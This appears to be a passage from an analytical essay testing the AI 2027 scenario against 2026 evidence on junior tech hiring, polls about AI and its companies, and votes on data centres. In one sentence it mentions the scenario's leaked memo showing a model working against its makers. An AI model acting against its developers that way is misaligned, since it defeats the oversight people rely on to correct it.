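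Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied AI adoption in Denmark and found little effect on employment or earnings. Research in Finland and Norway has also found little effect on young workers. South Korea looks more like the United States. Yu and Moon report that 52% of its workers use AI at work and that adverts for IT jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024. Only 4.4% of the adverts were for beginners' jobs. These national differences suggest that AI's effect on beginners depends on how employers respond to it. Nordic firms may use it differently or have less reason to cut costs.

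The most convincing evidence would come from firms that adopted AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to staffing, such as the date on which they review their software contracts. Among American firms whose review dates led them to adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, hiring for technical jobs fell by 36% and hiring of junior software engineers fell by 45%. Departures did not detectably change. Juniors who worked on systems and infrastructure were unaffected, which fits an effect of AI on coding better than a general hiring freeze. These results apply only to firms whose decision depended on the review date, so the 45% can't be extended to the whole country. But together with the payroll records, they make it likely that AI is now reducing the hiring of junior programmers.

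### From turmoil to a near-halt in hiring

AI 2027's claim about late 2026 has held up fairly well. Employment has fallen sharply among the youngest developers and grown among older ones, which is close to the split the scenario describes. Its claim about July 2027 is much stronger, and hiring would have to fall a long way for it to be true.

About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, since the group spans four years of age. If firms stopped hiring people under 26, the group would therefore shrink by about 25% a year even if nobody quit. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI was falling in mid-2026 by 5.4% a year among young women and 3.1% among young men. Employers must therefore have been replacing roughly 80% to 90% of the workers who turned 26. Young programmers may be doing worse than this average, but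 a near-halt in hiring would still be a much steeper drop than the decline of the past four years.

Students are already reacting. Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from colleges. Over two years, undergraduate programmes have lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes 27%. The decline won't help people looking for a first job in 2027, because most of that year's graduates chose their subject around 2023, before it began. A large class will be competing for fewer openings. If hiring recovers around 2030, employers may find too few graduates.

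Some economists expect a recovery. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that cheaper software increases demand for it, and points out that firms employed more developers after earlier tools improved. Crane and Soto's finding that coding jobs are still growing gives this some support. But total employment could rise without helping beginners much if experienced engineers use AI to do the extra work.

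### The October 2027 figures

By October 2027 in the scenario, AI does a quarter of 2024's remote jobs, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs. If a fifth of them, or 32 million, work remotely, AI does the work of 8 million people. One point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people, so AI 2027 has to account for the other 6.3 million.

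Finding other jobs for those 6.3 million workers within twelve months would take more than four times the recent rate of job growth. Official payroll employment grew by 3.1% between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 1.4 million jobs a year. Some of the losses could have come before October 2026, since the scenario counts from 2024, but the data show no displacement on that scale. A forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* puts growth in total American employment at 1% by 2027, which is also far too little.

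People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so some of the missing workers could have retired early or gone back to college. If all 6.3 million did so, the labour force would shrink by almost 4%. Economists would notice this at once, and the one-point rise in unemployment would look misleading.

Slower hiring wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose 15% of remote workers leave their jobs each year and firms replace only half of them. About 2.4 million positions would disappear without layoffs. But the people who would have filled those positions would still need work, and they would count as unemployed while they looked for it. Just as many jobs would be lost, but the losses would fall on younger people.

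The most plausible explanation is that most people keep their jobs and AI does part of the work. If each of the 32 million remote workers handed a quarter of their tasks to AI, it would be doing 8 million jobs' worth of work without anyone having to leave. This is closer to what has happened so far. Dominski and colleagues report that in surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, an average of 45% of workers in an occupation said they used generative AI at work. A one-point rise in unemployment is then believable, but "25% of jobs" would describe tasks done by AI rather than jobs lost.

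If AI 2027 means that most of the 8 million jobs are gone, the figure is very hard to believe. If ADP's payroll sample matched the whole country, exposed occupations would have about 1.4 million fewer workers aged 22 to 25 than if they had kept pace with other occupations. That is probably an overestimate, and it includes every cause over three and a half years. Eight million is almost six times as many, and most of those jobs would have to disappear in about 16 months to be gone by October 2027.

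Even a one-point rise in the unemployment rate could do serious harm if most of the newly unemployed were young. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of American jobs, or 40 million. If all 1.7 million newly unemployed people were under 30, the unemployment rate for that age group would rise by about four points.

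## How unpopular AI and its leading companies are

Young people have turned against AI fastest, and they also lose most when firms stop hiring. In June 2026, for the first time, a majority of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, as McClain and Park reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

In AI 2027, 60% of the public disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027, and its net approval is −35%. Most real polls measure opinion of AI in general, which had a net score of between −20 and −43 in the main polls of 2026. These scores can't replace a company's rating, because a person can fear AI, have no opinion of OpenAI and like ChatGPT. Pollsters have published very few full ratings of AI companies, so the best substitute is the net rating of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which is about −10 among all adults.

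### AI in general

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. That gives a net score of −43, which is worse than OpenBrain's.

Pew's middle answer accounts for much of this. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, Our World in Data) compares five surveys that recruit people at random, and leaves out online polls that anyone can join. In one of the five, a Quinnipiac University survey with no middle answer, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. The negative share is close to Pew's, but the positive share is almost four times as large. The two questions differ in other ways too, but many people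 who choose Pew's middle answer would probably lean towards the positive side if they had to choose. Quinnipiac's net −21 is the fairer comparison with the OpenBrain figures, which also have no middle answer.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey about AI's likely impact over the next 20 years. People were much less gloomy about the impact on their own lives than on society. In March, NBC News asked registered voters whether they had positive or negative feelings about AI.

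| Poll (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | In between or unsure (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52 | 9 | 37 | −43 |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Impact on society | 40 | 16 | 44 | −24 |
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | Impact on them personally | 31 | 23 | 46 | −8 |
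| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 adults | More harm or more good | 55 | 34 | 11 | −21 |
| NBC News, March | Registered voters | Feelings about AI | 46 | 26 | 27 | −20 |

The NBC poll led to headlines that Americans like AI less than Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out President Trump's deportations. Fortune (2026) gives ICE a net rating of −18, two points better than AI's. But more voters viewed ICE negatively (56%) than AI (46%). AI's net rating is lower only because fewer voters viewed it positively. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* reports that 27% were neutral about AI.

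Two more of the surveys Roser compared had similar results. Gallup and Bentley University surveyed 3,270 adults on 4–11 May. Their question included a middle answer, and only 9% of respondents chose the positive one. In a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* on 9–13 October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. More people said bad than good, with 17% choosing "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

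### Slower development and fewer jobs

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew's February survey also let people answer "not sure", which 16% did, but 63% still thought AI was moving too quickly. This result therefore depends much less on the wording than the ratings of AI do.

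CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

In AI 2027, the White House continues AI development because it fears losing to China. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Slightly fewer than half felt the same about competing with China. The public also doesn't seem very worried that a pause would hurt the economy. In an August survey by Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, only 26% expected an economic downturn to be a major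 problem if AI development paused. People gave these answers without facing any consequences, though, and might change them if a pause lowered the value of their pensions.

Job losses are the most common worry. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expect more. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Konduparty (2026), 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not.

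People can expect AI to enrich the country and still fear for their jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the first results of a monthly index by Axios and the polling company CivicScience, which surveyed more than 7,300 adults online on 1–26 October. The statement that AI would speed up economic growth had a net score of +10, while the statement that it would create more jobs scored −30.4. The overall index was 41.8 out of 100, where anything below 50 is negative. In AI 2027, the White House tries to calm voters in August 2027 by pointing to a stock-market boom. Many Americans already expect AI to bring growth without jobs, so a boom would confirm their view without easing their worry about work.

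### Changes by age and party since 2023

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The national figure has barely changed since, but the results for particular groups have changed a lot.

| Group | More concerned than excited, 2023 (%) | 2026 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| Aged 18–29 | 42 | 55 | +13 |
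| Aged 30–49 | 48 | 51 | +3 |
| Aged 50–64 | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Aged 65 and over | 61 | 59 | −2 |
| Democrats | 46 | 56 | +10 |
| Republicans | 59 | 49 | −10 |

Gallup (2026) describes a somewhat different trend, in which attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Like Pew, it finds that young adults have soured most. They have become more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it.

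Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats did. The two parties were level in 2025, and Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that Democrats now worry more. Most of the change comes from the ends of the political spectrum. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Among Democrats, 75% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 58% in 2024. The Republican share has barely changed, at 68%.

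Other polls show the same divide. In the AP-NORC survey, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats considered the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

This split makes 60% disapproval harder to reach. If the parties are equally large and half of Republicans disapprove of OpenBrain, about 70% of Democrats would also have to disapprove. That is possible, but a president who openly backs OpenBrain, as the one in AI 2027 does, could persuade some of his own voters to approve of it.

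### Rising use alongside dislike

Americans are using AI much more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them every day. The share using ChatGPT has risen from 18% in 2023 to 44%. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide.

People who know these products mostly like them. YouGov measures whether people have a good or bad impression of a brand, counting only those who have heard of it. ChatGPT scored +22.4 and Anthropic's Claude +15.2, compared with an average of +10.4 for AI brands. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Only half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users thought chatbots helped and one in ten thought they hurt.

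Some people who dislike AI also use it. Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 55% are more concerned than excited about AI, so at least 21% must be in both groups (66 + 55 − 100).

People can find AI useful and still think it harms society, which explains most of the contradiction. A student may find that ChatGPT saves her hours of work and still fear that employers will hire fewer graduates because of it. Giving it up wouldn't protect the job market, and she would fall behind classmates who kept using it. Pew's figures fit this explanation. People are positive about what chatbots do for their productivity, slightly negative about AI's impact on their own lives, and far more negative about its impact on society.

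Some people also have little choice about using AI. Landymore (2026) points out in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* that many employers require their staff to use it and that bosses are often keener on it than workers are. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work, though it didn't ask how many of them had to.

Using AI does not seem to make people dislike it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbot use among people aged 50 to 64 rose from 25% to 42% between 2024 and 2026. Concern in that age group fell by nine points over the same period. People aged 30 to 49 are about as likely to use chatbots daily as those under 30, but 39% of them expect AI to be bad for society, compared with 48% of the younger group. Young adults are probably reacting to something besides the products, and a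 poor market for first jobs is an obvious candidate.

AI 2027 is right to depict Agent-3-mini as hugely useful and its maker as unpopular in the same month. Its claim that 10% of Americans will consider an AI a close friend by then is further from the evidence. In February 2026, 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, but only 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, the figures were 20% and 7%.

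### OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their leaders

The most direct evidence about companies is a co/efficient poll of 1,566 registered voters, conducted by text message and landline on 2–4 May 2026. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives the results for two groups of four companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and X/xAI had net ratings between −20 and −42, while Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft averaged +20. The announcement doesn't give a separate score for each company or the share of voters without an opinion.

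The table shows these results alongside the ratings of individual leaders. "No opinion" includes people who were neutral about a leader or had never heard of them.

| Subject | Source | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | No opinion (%) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | AI 2027, for July 2027 | 25 | 60 | 15 | −35 |
| OpenAI | Veleonis, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Between −20 and −42 |
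| Anthropic | Veleonis, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Between −20 and −42 |
| Google | Veleonis, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | In a group averaging +20 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Verasight, April 2026 | 18 | 28 | 55 | −10 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | YouGov, undated | 16 | 26 | 58 | −10 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Veleonis, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | −51 |
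| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Veleonis, May 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given | −33 |

Altman's net ratings differ by 41 points between polls. In Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a survey of 2,000 adults on 21–23 April, 31% were not familiar with him. YouGov's *Sam Altman* page had a similar result, with 43% never having heard of him. A poll less than two weeks after Verasight's gave him a net rating of −51, which means at least 51% viewed him unfavourably, nearly twice the share Verasight found.

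Counting only people with an opinion would lower Verasight's figure to −22, so it can't explain the whole difference. The net rating of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is also unusually low in the co/efficient poll, at −66. It was about −16 in a poll published in January by Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against big technology companies. Registered voters, or people who answer political text messages, may be more critical than other adults. Either way, the company ratings in the co/efficient poll are probably too negative as well.

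People know AI products far better than the companies that make them. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Claude. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked about strong feelings toward particular AI companies, most respondents had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

People can distrust the AI industry without having detailed opinions. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In Anthropic's own survey, described in Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over". In July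 2027 of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the public likewise sees AI as a plot by large technology companies.

Some of these ratings now differ by party too. In an annual survey of company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios (2026). The Washington Times (2026) puts the gap for Anthropic at only one point.

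Voters' goodwill towards Google, built over decades of selling search, email and maps, doesn't extend far into AI. When co/efficient asked which of the eight companies people most trusted to develop AI responsibly, Google came first with just 10%, while 59% chose none of them or were unsure. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) quotes a commentator who credits Google and Microsoft with "more savvy" communications than the specialist AI companies. The article contrasts this with Amodei, who repeated his warning of a serious employment crisis just after Anthropic had unveiled a powerful new model.

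### Whether −35 is too low

A rating of −35 is too low for OpenAI today, if Altman's ratings among all adults are a fair guide. That figure is within co/efficient's range, but the poll's ratings of the companies' leaders are outliers. OpenAI may also be slightly more popular than its chief executive, as it is in co/efficient's results.

The scenario's 15% unsure is further from real polling than its net rating is. More than half of adults have no opinion of Altman. If that share fell to 15% and the new opinions split the same way as existing ones, his rating would be 33% favourable and 52% unfavourable, or net −19. To reach the scenario's 25% favourable and 60% unfavourable, about four in five of the new opinions would have to be unfavourable.

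That could happen by July 2027. At that point in AI 2027, OpenBrain has just announced that it has achieved AGI, and companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers. Newcomers who first pay attention to a company because of lost jobs are unlikely to split in their opinions of it the way today's better-informed minority does. If the labour market were stronger, a rating of about −20 would be more likely.

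The forecast also depends on which company leads. Harms expected the leading company to have a positive rating by 2028, which looks wrong for OpenAI or Anthropic but could be right for Google. Google would start from a positive rating and could lose a lot of support before becoming as unpopular as OpenBrain.

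## Whether dislike turns into attention, protest and votes

In AI 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain in July 2027, but only 20% name AI as the country's most important problem in October, even after the leak. The gap is much wider in real polls, where more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI but almost nobody names it as the country's biggest problem. Even so, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November 2026.

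AI 2027 mixes several descriptions of the public: most people underestimate the pace of AI progress in May 2027, "no one agrees on what it is" by July, and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. It says much less about the simpler explanation that people know AI matters but care more about the cost of living. That explanation matters to the story because a leak could inform people about AI without reducing their living costs.

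### Other problems come first

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* figures for autumn 2026, 26% of respondents named the government, 17% the cost of living, 15% the economy, 9% immigration and 7% fuel prices. Gallup has no category for AI, and 1% named the nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology".

At 20%, AI would have ranked second on that list, behind complaints about the government. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, it ranks first with 20%, so complaints about the government would also have to fall by at least six points.

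The 1% probably understates how many people are concerned about AI. Someone who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill may answer "the cost of living", and a graduate who blames AI for a failed job search may answer "jobs". But the scenario's 20% would miss the same people, so the comparison is still fair.

Other questions asked the same autumn produced far higher figures. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults and a Gallup survey of registered voters. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC News exit poll.

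| Question | Source | AI or data centres (%) | Other issues in the same poll (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country | Gallup, autumn | 1 | Government 26, cost of living 17 |
| What drove people's vote | Cygnal, reported by Mills | 1 | Not given |
| Data-centre construction "extremely important" to their vote | Gallup, reported by EconoTimes | 30 | Situation in Iran 47 |
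| AI among the most important issues in their vote | AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes | 35 | Economy 85, cost of living 84, health care 69, Iran war 64 |
| Data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote | NBC News, reported by Nazzaro and Frazin | 56 | Not given |

The less a question makes people choose between issues, the higher the figure. Very few people named AI in Gallup's open question or in the poll by Cygnal, Brent Buchanan's firm, where it competed with every other concern. In the AP-NORC survey, people could pick as many issues as they liked, and about a third included AI. The NBC question was about data centres alone, so voters could call them a major factor without comparing them with other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a similar result, in which over half of voters considered data centres a major factor but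 other issues mattered more.

So AI is a secondary concern for perhaps a third of the country and the main concern for very few. This also explains how an issue that drove 1% of votes could win 40 of 41 local contests. A candidate for Congress holds dozens of positions, and most voters choose based on the economy. But a ballot measure on a data centre covers only that issue, so a secondary concern is enough to decide it.

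AI would rise up Gallup's list if more people felt it in their own lives. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. But 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, so many people seem to expect the losses to fall on others.

The list can change quickly once a problem reaches household budgets. Fuel prices are probably at 7% because of the Hormuz crisis, and the Iran war was one of voters' three leading issues in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). On the scenario's own dates, AI would have about a year to go from 1% to 20%. If AI advances at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the equivalent of October 2027 falls between January and November 2028, so the rise could take up to two years. A visible wave of layoffs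 could probably cause a rise that large, but another year of gradually worsening opinion probably couldn't.

### Ignorance, disagreement and AI friends

Many Americans know little about the newest AI systems. Only about half of the people in Verasight's June survey had heard of Claude, one of the leading models. Buchanan told focus groups that data centres help run services such as GPS navigation and Netflix. According to Mills, some participants replied that those services already worked fine, so they saw no need for more. People who think of data centres this way have little idea what AI companies want the computing power for.

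Gallup found that familiarity with AI and negative views of it have risen together in every age group. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. People familiar with ChatGPT don't necessarily know what a company's unreleased models can do, and nobody outside OpenBrain could learn about Agent-4 by using the company's products. Still, ignorance seems more likely to limit dislike of AI than to cause it.

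To make AI a higher priority for the public, a leak would have to do more than inform people. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that by October 2026 even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Anyone following the news could have heard those warnings, yet AI still ranked far behind the economy and health care. The memo in AI 2027 is more alarming than a general warning because it contains evidence that a particular model is working against its makers, but it would still reach an audience that has heard AI executives talk about danger before.

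The second explanation, that people can't agree on what is happening, is weaker than AI 2027 makes it. Americans agree to a surprising extent on what they want. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) gives the results of a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, who had to choose between pairs of policies:

- 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.
- 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI.
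- 63% preferred a ban to no regulation.

The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and forcing people to choose may make their opinions look firmer than they are. However, Quinnipiac University got a similar answer in September with a different question. EconoTimes reports that 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

Americans disagree, or have no view, on whom to trust to regulate AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Similarly, few people in the AP-NORC poll that Boston 25 News covered gave either party an advantage on AI, and 67% disapproved of the way President Trump was handling it. A voter who wants stricter rules but expects them from neither party has no obvious way to vote for them, which keeps AI out of national elections even when most people want the same thing.

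Some of the anger has no specific target. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any single thing AI was doing. That feeling is closer to the public's confusion in July 2027 of the scenario, and it would be hard for a politician to turn into a bill.

There is little sign that AI products are distracting people from AI politics. In February 2026, only 4% of adults, and 7% of those under 30, used chatbots for companionship. The national share would have to more than double by July 2027 to reach the scenario's 10% who consider a chatbot a close friend. The real gap is larger, because some people who use chatbots for companionship surely don't consider them close friends. More convincing chatbots could raise the number quickly.

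Even if 10% of Americans had an AI friend, they would be too few to explain a national lack of interest. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for company, so if this made people complacent, the effect should have been strongest among them. Instead, their opinion of AI has worsened fastest. Comparing age groups can't rule out that the 7% with AI companions are unusually content, but they are too few to change the result.

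### Small protests and two attacks

In AI 2027, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, that protest has no obvious real counterpart. The best-known protests against AI companies in 2026 were in London in February and in San Francisco in March and July. The March protest drew a couple of hundred people at most, about a fiftieth of the scenario's crowd.

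Protests against AI companies may have stayed small partly because their demands are hard to meet locally. Opponents of a data centre can go to a council meeting, collect signatures and vote, but opponents of superintelligence don't have these options. Protesters who march past an office in San Francisco are asking a company to do something that its competitors might not copy. A crowd of 10,000 would probably need a different cause, such as layoffs in a large industry with strong unions. In the scenario, people go to Washington because they fear for their jobs.

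In April 2026, people also attacked the homes of Sam Altman and an Indianapolis councilman. AI 2027 mentions nothing comparable. One or two people can carry out such an attack, so these cases provide very little evidence about the size of the opposition.

### The opposition to data centres

Most of the organised opposition has tried to stop data centres from being built. In four polls between August and November 2026, between 65% and 76% of respondents opposed a data centre in their own community. The lowest figure comes from an August poll of 1,000 adults, which the survey researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In that poll, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% were opposed and 21% were in favour.

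The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, while 10% mentioned the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% brought up AI itself, expressing a general distrust of it or its makers.

People who worked on the elections disagree about how far to trust those stated reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and used to manage Republican campaigns, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for a fear of being replaced by AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, took the complaints about water and power seriously but thought wider anxiety about AI also influenced how people saw the buildings. Buchanan's focus groups support Persily to some extent, because participants called data centres "soulless" places where nobody works, a complaint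 that has little to do with noise. But Angela Huffman, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI in general. In WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), her concerns are farmland, tax breaks and the lack of public input.

Residents of a town can oppose a data center both for its local effects and because they distrust AI. That distrust makes them less willing to put up with a building they would dislike anyway. A developer who buried the cables, recycled the water and paid for a new power plant would win some of them over, because not all of them are voting against AI itself.

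The first referendum against data centres in the US passed in April 2026, when Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb with a large data centre project that Trump had backed, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres altogether. According to Governing, the investment firm that had proposed one there had withdrawn in March and chose not to contest the vote. A campaign can therefore stop a project months before anyone votes, which a count of successful ballot measures would not show.

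By 3 November there were 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of all voters rejected data centres. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, found that people at almost every door raised utility bills and data centres before anything else.

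Voters went furthest in Ohio, where all 18 communities with measures on the ballot chose limits on data centres, many by around four to one. In Piqua, voters banned data centres and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier. Local politicians may see the recall as a stronger warning than the ban. In AI 2027, no elected official loses office over AI before the story splits into two endings.

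The measures are narrower than the headlines suggest. According to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), many apply only to data centres above a certain size, most often 25 megawatts of power, or only for a fixed period, such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt limit would still rule out anything a leading AI company would want to build, since Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's power needs in 2026 at 6 gigawatts, 240 times as much. Some limits also last for years. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

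Timing weakens these votes more than size does. State law often protects projects that are already approved. Ohio has more than 200 data centres planned or under construction, and those with permits will mostly go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The National Law Review adds that new limits make existing sites more valuable because they face less new competition. A company that built early, as OpenBrain did, might lose less from these votes than rivals trying to catch up.

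Statewide limits would be harder to avoid, but few exist so far. Texas is the most important case. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called the state the future centre of AI development in 2025, but announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. The state shut down its automatic permit system after the advocacy group Public Citizen found that some permits were still being issued. In Ohio, the campaign group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts. Voters in Arkansas and North Dakota were due to decide further local measures in December.

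### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Congressional staff didn't expect AI to become an election issue. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included the cost of living. Staffers were right that the cost of living would matter more, but they underestimated how useful AI and data centres could be to candidates who needed an example of rising bills and corporate favours.

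Two networks of political groups spent money specifically on AI. Public First, which wants stricter rules and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won. For Leading the Future, the figure was 41 of 48, with two races still undecided.

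The industry's 85% success rate is misleading, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto and AI groups' spending together in competitive races. These groups backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve races called, spending $74.7 million on the losers and $28.3 million on the winners. Most of that money probably came from crypto, since crypto's main group, Fairshake, spent $166 million by itself. White's figures are therefore better evidence that technology money couldn't overcome a bad year for Republicans than that voters punished AI companies.

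The table shows five contests in which AI or data centres were prominent. The details come from NDTV Profit; Nazzaro and Frazin; and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026).

| Contest | AI's part in the campaign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa promised to halt data centre construction and called Abbott's own pause a pause in name only | Hinojosa (Democrat) beat Abbott |
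| Ohio senator | Sherrod Brown's side attacked Jon Husted for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers | Brown (Democrat) beat Husted |
| South Carolina senator | Groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham | Graham (Republican) lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points |
| Colorado's 8th district, House | Manny Rutinel campaigned on the AI law he had helped to write for the state | Rutinel (Democrat) won |
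| Democratic primary in upper Manhattan, House, June | Public First spent $15 million for Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law; Leading the Future spent $8 million against him | Bores lost |

Four of the five results went against the industry, but Democrats were winning almost everywhere. Trump's approval was between 32% and 36% in the autumn polls, petrol was expensive and the Iran war was unpopular, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo tried to separate the effect of opposition to data centres from the Democrats' wider advantage. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with a Democratic vote after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people often adopt the positions of candidates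 they already like, so some voters may oppose data centres because they support Democrats, rather than the reverse.

Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both grew more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so their results don't make the effect on votes any clearer. At most, data centres probably added a little to the Democrats' lead, enough to matter in a close race but too little to explain the result in Congress.

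Party also mattered less in the local votes. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas among the places that restricted data centres. Many Republicans must have voted both to keep a data centre out of town and to re-elect a member of Congress who supported data centres.

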